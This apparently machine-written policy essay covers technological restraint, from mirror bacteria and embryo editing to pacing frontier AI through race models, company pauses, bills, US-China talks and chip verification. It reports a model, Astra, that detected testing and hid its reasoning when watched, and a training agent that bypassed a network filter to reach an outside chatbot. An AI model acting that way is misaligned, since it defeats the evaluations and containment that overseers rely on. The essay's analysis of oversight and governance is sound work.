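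Some people are nonetheless willing to fund the technology that the law is holding back. In 2025 Brian Armstrong, the billionaire founder of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, said he was ready to fund an American embryo-editing company, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. One start-up, Bootstrap Bio, had considered human trials in Honduras, where it might have avoided American rules. Another, Manhattan Genomics, told NPR (2025) that it wanted to do the work openly. Some observers thought the Trump administration might relax the restrictions.

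Both companies soon closed. Bootstrap stopped work in late 2025, and Undark (2026) reports that Manhattan Genomics shut down in March. The Center for Genetics and Society mentions money problems and internal conflict, which are common reasons for start-ups to fail. Manhattan's co-founder Cathy Tie launched a new company, Origin Genomics, on March 19, according to the Center's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) describes another company, Preventive, whose founder plans to explore the same field.

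The science is improving. Researchers reported in 2026 that they had corrected harmful variants of two genes in human embryos using base editing, which changes one DNA letter without cutting through both strands. Their efficiency was fairly high, but they wrote that use in patients was still premature, as the Center for Genetics and Society notes. The law will be harder to defend if editing becomes safe, because its supporters will no longer be able to cite medical danger.

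### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of life's molecules have a mirror image, as a left glove mirrors a right one. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. An immune system recognises microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so it might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. In the worst case it would spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

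In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of the danger of mirror bacteria in the journal Science. They asked researchers not to create them, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe. They thought creating them would take at least a decade. One signatory, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped, so the appeal changed at least one research plan.

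The scientists did not object to mirror molecules on their own. The body breaks these down slowly, which could make them useful as long-lasting drugs, and chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. It is harder to decide what to do about the steps in between. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could make mirror drugs much more cheaply but would also remove an important obstacle to creating a mirror bacterium.

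Nobody had reported making a mirror bacterium by 2026. This is weak evidence that the restraint works, since the scientists hadn't expected anyone to manage it so soon. They have given up little so far, because no company or patient depends on such an organism. Researchers would lose more by giving up work on mirror ribosomes. Berg's generation acted when the experiments were already possible, but mirror biologists may be able to keep the dangerous experiment from ever becoming easy if they can agree on where to stop.

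### Whether technology follows a fixed course

Some people think that cases like these make little difference in the long run. The best-known recent version of this argument is *The future of AI is already written*, a 2025 essay by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. The essay compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't keep it from reaching the bottom.

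Mechanize argues that people tend to invent things soon after they become possible. It estimates that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. Mechanize also points to the Aztecs and the Spanish, who both had irrigation, currency and bureaucracies when they met, despite having been apart for more than 10,000 years. It reasons that if societies with so little in common reach the same solutions, there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

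Mechanize accepts that people have restricted nuclear power, but thinks this was easy because they could burn coal or gas instead. It thinks the real test is whether people can hold back a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages and has no substitute. It gives nuclear weapons as an example and expects AI that fully replaces workers to be another. Mechanize argues that this AI would outcompete tools that only assist people, so trying to build those tools instead would at best delay full automation.

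In *Technocalvinism*, the entrepreneur Luke Drago replies that societies often leave useful inventions unused. Before the Spanish arrived, people in Mexico put wheels on toys but didn't use wheels for transport, even though they built good roads and could have pushed carts by hand. Drago also argues that Mechanize's claim about overwhelming advantages can't be proved wrong, because whenever people give up a technology, Mechanize can say that its advantage must not have been overwhelming.

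The five cases fit this narrower claim but hardly test it. Ordinary jets could replace supersonic ones, other fuels could replace uranium, and embryo testing can replace most embryo editing. Mirror bacteria offer no obvious advantage to anyone. Recombinant DNA had the most unusual value of the five, and scientists resumed work on it within months, as Mechanize would expect. A better test would rank technologies by their expected advantages before anyone knew which would go ahead.

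Mechanize's broader claim is that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in the same order and in the same way, whatever people choose. The cases fit this claim less well. France and the United States had access to similar reactors but built very different electricity systems. The choice affected which fuels people burned and how much pollution they breathed for half a century. Even if the difference was only a delay, it mattered to people who became ill in the meantime.

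Drago adds that Mechanize has a reason to want people to believe its argument, since it is recruiting engineers who might otherwise hesitate. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes the more substantial objection that Mechanize ignores the possibility of humanity getting better at coordinating. Although *Water Above the Ocean* largely shares Mechanize's view of technology, it complains that Mechanize offers almost no support for its further claim that full automation would turn out well.

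Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, points out in *The Coming Wave* that the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and that Japan shut out most of the world for centuries, but both eventually adopted the technologies they had resisted. Charlie Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, answers that people can hold a technology back for a while even if it spreads eventually, and that a short pause in AI development might be vital to humanity's survival. He also doubts that old inventions are a good guide to AI, because individual tinkerers developed many of them, whereas a few very large companies build the most capable AI.

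Harrison looked for cases where protest made a difference. He estimates that protest raised the chance of Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s by 30 to 50 percentage points. He spent only a few hours on each case, so this is an informed guess, and he has taken part in AI protests himself. Still, powerful companies backed genetically modified crops, so the case is useful evidence that commercial interests don't always win.

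### Stopping, delaying and changing the form

Mechanize mainly argues that a technology can't be stopped for good, and none of the five cases proves otherwise. Congress stopped one American supersonic aircraft, but Concorde flew and other companies are trying again. American nuclear power stagnated for decades but did not disappear. The bans on inheritable gene editing have held for several years, and the appeal about mirror bacteria is too recent to judge.

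Examples of delay are much easier to find, and as the break-even calculation showed, delay can be worthwhile even if general AI still arrives at the end. How people used the time also mattered in the historical cases. Biologists used it to agree on containment rules and breed weaker bacteria. The American nuclear industry was less able to build reactors after its long slowdown than before.

A delay might also be followed by a sudden jump if other advances build up in the meantime, which in AI is called an overhang. The concern is that better chips would accumulate during a pause and developers would use them all at once when it ended. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no past example. That is mildly reassuring, but few of the technologies it examined depended on an input that other industries would have kept improving during a pause as quickly as they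 improve chips.

Restrictions can also change what people build. Genentech made a synthetic gene partly because it faced looser rules, and engineers designed quieter supersonic aircraft because noise was the main obstacle to flying over land. The developers could still sell the insulin or speed that customers wanted. Redirecting AI towards narrow systems is an attempt to do the same, but it can't satisfy customers who want a general system.

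### How general AI compares

Harrison suggests comparing AI with other technologies by who develops them and what they are worth commercially and strategically. The table also compares how easily outsiders could notice a violation and what people could use instead of the technology. The entries are rough judgements, and those for the five cases describe the period when people were deciding whether to hold back.

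| Technology | Profit | Military value | Number of actors | Visibility of violations | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Little at first, large within a decade | Some, for biological weapons | Few laboratories, soon many | Low: the work fits in an ordinary laboratory | Safer versions of the same experiments |
| Supersonic airliners | Doubtful | Low for passenger aircraft | Three national or joint projects | Very high: people hear the boom | Ordinary jets |
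| US nuclear power | Doubtful once costs rose | Indirect | Dozens of utilities, a few reactor builders | Very high: nobody can hide a power station | Coal and gas |
| Inheritable gene editing | Possible but unproven | Low | A few companies, many capable clinics | Low: a birth could stay secret | Embryo testing for most couples |
| Mirror bacteria | Almost none | Low, since they could harm their maker | Few laboratories | Low | Mirror molecules made by chemists |
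| General AI | Very large revenue already | High | A few leading developers, many behind them | Medium for large data centres, low for copied models | Narrow AI in some fields |

Of the technologies in the table, general AI has the largest profits and the greatest military value. Maas notes that it also lacks some features that made restraint easier in the past, such as a long development period without a profitable product. A nuclear-powered aircraft would have earned nothing until it flew, whereas each new AI model can bring in revenue that pays for the next.

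The small number of leading developers is more encouraging, because a rule is easier to apply to a few companies. How visible AI training is depends partly on policy. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan to make training easier to see by moving all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and having inspectors track new chips from the factory.

Recombinant DNA is probably the closest of the five to general AI, since it had many uses and soon became very profitable. Its history suggests that a short pause on specific experiments is achievable and can make a technology safer. But the biologists could tolerate an occasional breach, like the San Francisco team's in 1977, whereas a single escape by a general AI system might be irreversible.

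## Enforcing a limit among rivals and checking that it works

The biologists who postponed their experiments in 1974 had little money at stake, but AI developers sell what they build, and each expects the others to use any pause to overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had both held back.

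### When the winner of a race can also lose

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, doubted that AI fits this description. In her model of an ordinary arms race, two players have ten units of wealth each. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. For AI, she adds a chance that building destroys both players' wealth. If p is that chance, developer A can expect these results:

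| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −10 |
| A builds | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

If A builds alone, it pays one unit, loses its own ten with probability p and otherwise gains B's ten, which comes to 9 − 20p. With no danger at all, A should build whatever B does, and since B reasons the same way, both lose a unit for nothing. With certain disaster, A should hold back even if B builds. In Grace's own example, p is 50%, and A does best by copying B. Comparing the two rows for other values of p gives the full range:

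| A's estimate of the danger | A's best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever B does |
| 45% to 90% | Do the same as B |
| Above 90% | Hold back, whatever B does |

The two developers may disagree about the danger. Suppose A puts the chance of disaster at 20% and B puts it at 60%. A builds regardless. B would prefer that nobody built, but it expects A to go ahead. In that case B loses 7 units by building and 10 by holding back, so it builds too. The people running B can sincerely think the race will probably end in disaster and still join it.

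Two worried developers could also fail to stop, because each has to trust the other. In the middle range, A should hold back only if the chance that B builds is below (20p − 9) ÷ 10p, where p is the danger. If the danger is 50%, A has to be at least 80% sure that B will stop, but if it is 60%, A has to be only 50% sure. Reliable inspection could provide that confidence without changing anyone's opinion of the danger.

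Grace made up the numbers, and in her model extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the lower boundary falls from 45% to about 8%. The upper boundary stays at 90% because a second builder adds no danger in the model. A second hurried project would probably add some in reality, which is another reason not to join.

In a more detailed model, each side divides its effort between capability and safety, and half of its safety work also helps the other side. In one case Grace describes, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the opponent is racing as fast as it can. The best choice is still to work entirely on safety and give up any chance of finishing first, because making the likely winner safer is worth more. She considers these models crude and concludes only that racing isn't obviously right. The friends she argues with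 reply that the winner might ignore the safety research, or might impose bad values on everyone permanently. People who think a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction have much more reason to race.

### What companies have done alone

In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that the resulting safety tests were inconclusive. About half the time, the new model, Astra, detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

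The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI then suspended other training and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

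On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January at the earliest. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the delay as one of several voluntary first steps towards the law he would like. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and it bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety.

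Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others will follow, including leaders of its capabilities research. Anthropic is redirecting its own staff, but toward making general AI safer rather than building narrow AI. Amodei calls the measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

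Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, but Anthropic may not have lost much ground. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that METR found Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast by October as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic has delayed only pretraining, and a company working at double speed could stop all work for six weeks out of twelve and still get as far as it used to in twelve weeks.

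These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for weeks and survive. The companies' own rules suggest why longer pauses are unlikely. In 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Both rules resemble the middle row of the second table, where each developer's restraint depends on what it expects from the others.

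### Agreements between companies

In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They believe the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, likewise recommend preparing now through policies that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

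In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

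He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to the first step. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received full employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

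Competition law makes the second step difficult. If three developers agreed not to release a stronger model before July, a court could treat them like factories that had agreed to cut production. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in its guide *AI Pacing Agreements* that such a deal raises significant issues under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, oppose a new exemption and call the industry's request for one a ruse. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid most of the difficulty, since the companies would be obeying the government, not making a deal with one another.

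### What governments in the United States have required

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg, signed the White House accord, which relies mainly on internal and external auditors to assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that Trump sees the industry as critical to global competition and the stock market. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". If the leading country gains lasting military and economic power, a limit that only Americans obey could be worse for the United States than no limit.

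Zuckerberg suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, noting that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. If some companies evaded a slowdown, it could also leave one self-improving AI dominant, the outcome he warned about in August. His alternative depends on each company judging its own model correctly while its rivals continue developing theirs.

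The government has already done more under existing law than the accord requires. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted who could use finished models but did not stop either company from training new ones.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit what they build. Utah considered a similar bill. It failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

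Congress has several stronger proposals, but it had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

| Proposal | What it would do | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Set federal rules for developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations | Introduced in July, now under revision |
| Senate draft | Let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws | Under negotiation in September |
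| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until federal rules exist | Introduced in September |
| Industry draft | Let the government block a model only if it poses imminent catastrophic harm, and override some state laws | Circulated in October |
| Amodei's outline | Make a much more capable new model wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors, among other rules | An essay, not yet a bill |

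*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the Senate draft. The original FRONTIER Act would also have overridden some state rules, but a revision announced on November 19 would keep stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Amodei's waiting period would matter more as AI research sped up. Suppose developers now produce a new generation of models every 180 days, and automation cuts this to 30. A 90-day wait would lengthen the interval to 120 days, four times as long as without the rule but still shorter than today. This is consistent with the complaint by Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the non-profit CivAI, that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

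Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports two further criticisms. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted is the weak industry draft. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a given model may become, so approving models one by one could merely give risky work official approval. Hyperdimensional's author, who works at OpenAI, wants laws that keep people in control of AI development, but fears that broad rules against self-improvement could also block progress in medicine.

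Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, so even if every Democrat agreed, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A strong federal limit before January 2029 therefore probably requires Trump's consent or many Republicans to vote against him.

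### Agreement between the United States and China

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. More than 50,000 people had signed soon after its launch, according to the Center for AI Safety. The statement does not specify a compute limit, a way to inspect developers or a penalty for violations. MIRI's draft treaty provides many of those details. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" also relies on international agreement. No government has adopted either proposal.

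The two countries have agreed on much less. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping decided to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would answer the call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents.

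In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the US Treasury secretary says the leaders agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so it wouldn't stop a company in either country from training a more capable model.

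Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to chip technology. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, had already called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and hold back China's AI. Amodei combines cooperation on safety with tighter chip controls, so Chinese officials have some grounds for suspicion. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

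Grace points out that if the United States would accept a limit but fears that China would race ahead, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. This possibility is usually missing from American discussions.

### Checking what the chips are doing

The lower the limit, the harder it is to check. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁷ operations, Aguirre's ceiling, would keep about 290,000 of these chips busy for 100 days. At 1.5 kilowatts each with cooling, they would draw about 430 megawatts, which would be hard to hide. MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ is a thousand times lower, so a violator would need only about 290 chips for the same 100 days, and less power than a large office building can use.

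MIRI's draft would therefore monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory, much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium:

missing chips = chips made − chips registered − chips destroyed

Small errors matter here too. If factories make 5 million chips a year and 1% disappear, somebody may have 50,000. If connected, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours, but would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁷.

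Inspectors then have to find out what the registered chips are doing. Developers could log their work in short segments, and inspectors could choose some at random and run them again. If 1% of the segments conceal forbidden training, checking 300 random segments has a 95% chance of exposing at least one. For this to work, the logs have to cover every chip, and repeated calculations have to match the originals closely enough to reveal a false record. The same checks could show whether a supposed medical model was trained only on medical images or also on general text.

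Embedded evaluators and whistleblowers could catch violations that don't appear in logs, such as a plan to move research to another country. Evaluators need to be independent of the companies they inspect. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be one of its evaluators. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by collecting the money from developers and choosing the evaluators itself.

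### How a limit could go wrong

Work could move to developers the limit doesn't cover, who may be less careful. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If their lead is nine months and they drop to half speed while China continues at full speed, China catches up after 18 months. But at half speed, it would take two years to gain the extra year that Amodei hopes for. This helps explain why he also wants to restrict China's access to chips. The danger may be smaller than this calculation suggests, since Chinese developers learn partly from American models and could slow down when those stopped improving. Thezvi doubts that they would push the frontier much further after catching up.

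Signs of displacement would include staff moving to companies outside the limit, chips being rented abroad, and those companies improving faster than before. A narrowing gap between those companies and the leaders would not alone prove displacement, because the gap should also narrow if the limit works and the leaders slow down.

A pause could also end in an overhang. Suppose it lasts a year and stops large training runs but not chip purchases or research on training methods. If compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold in that time, as some estimates for 2025 and 2026 suggest, the first run after the pause could use the equivalent of 12 times as much compute as the last run before it. After a two-year pause at the same rates, it could use 144 times as much. The lack of past examples in AI Impacts' search is one reason to expect a smaller jump. Investors might also stop buying chips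 that nobody could use, and researchers would struggle to improve their methods without large experiments.

Regulators could see an overhang building if developers kept adding chips that the rules did not let them use for training. They could reduce the danger by limiting chip purchases as well, or by raising the ceiling in small steps when the pause ends.

Better training methods would weaken a compute cap even if every developer obeyed it, and AI research could speed this up. If training efficiency rose threefold a year, a model trained at the limit about two years from now would match one trained today with ten times as much compute. If efficiency rose ninefold a year, this would take about one year. A regulator could detect these gains by giving the same difficult tests each year to the best model trained just under the cap. If the scores kept rising quickly, the cap would need to come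 down.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. He wants regulators to block training or release when a model passes a threshold without matching improvements in safety. This approach doesn't weaken as methods improve, but regulators can test a model only once it exists, and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

Rules meant to restrain companies can also protect them from competition. The American Conservative argues that only rich, established developers could afford the costs of Amodei's plan, so they would have fewer competitors. To address this concern, Amodei would apply the law only to frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also exempt most start-ups, but not one that tried to catch up with the leaders. A strict cap might bar newcomers from ever catching up.

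The signs of entrenchment would be fewer new developers reaching the frontier, higher prices for the same service, and much longer approval times for newcomers than for established companies. Some loss of competition could be acceptable for the sake of safety, but not if the protected companies kept racing.

### A checklist for the first year

A funder or government should choose its measures before a redirection begins, because supporters will otherwise find something that improved and cite it as success. The table assumes a policy that limits general AI and funds narrow AI. The results it counts as failure are suggestions.

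| What to measure | A result that would count as failure |
|---|---|
| Compute used to research and train general AI | The total is higher than on the starting date, even if its share has fallen |
| Staff working on general AI | The number has not fallen, or most people in the new narrow posts came from universities |
| Rate of capability gain, including unreleased models | The best models improved as much as in the year before |
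| Open-weight models, which anyone can download | One of them passes the level of ability that the limit was meant to prevent |
| Foreign developers outside the limit | They improve faster than forecasters expected before it began |
| Output in the favoured fields | Independently confirmed results are no better than the earlier trend, or depend on general models |

The first two tests would be too strict for redirection without a limit, since general AI would keep growing. Evaluators could instead ask whether it grew more slowly than before. Redirection would count as a failure if spending on compute kept tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic.

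Capability is harder to judge from outside. Epoch AI's index provides a baseline, having risen by about 14 points a year before any limit, but it covers only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic has paused new frontier releases, so its public scores could stay flat while its internal models improved. Embedded evaluators would have to test the internal models, and enough of their findings would have to be public for others to check them. Some researchers doubted METR's study of Anthropic partly because the company had removed so much data from the published version.

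A year is too short to count cured patients or working fusion plants. Evaluators could count earlier results, such as drug candidates that laboratories have confirmed by experiment, or scan-reading systems that have passed an independent trial. They would also need to compare these results with those from similar fields that received no extra money, because medicine and energy research would have made some progress anyway.
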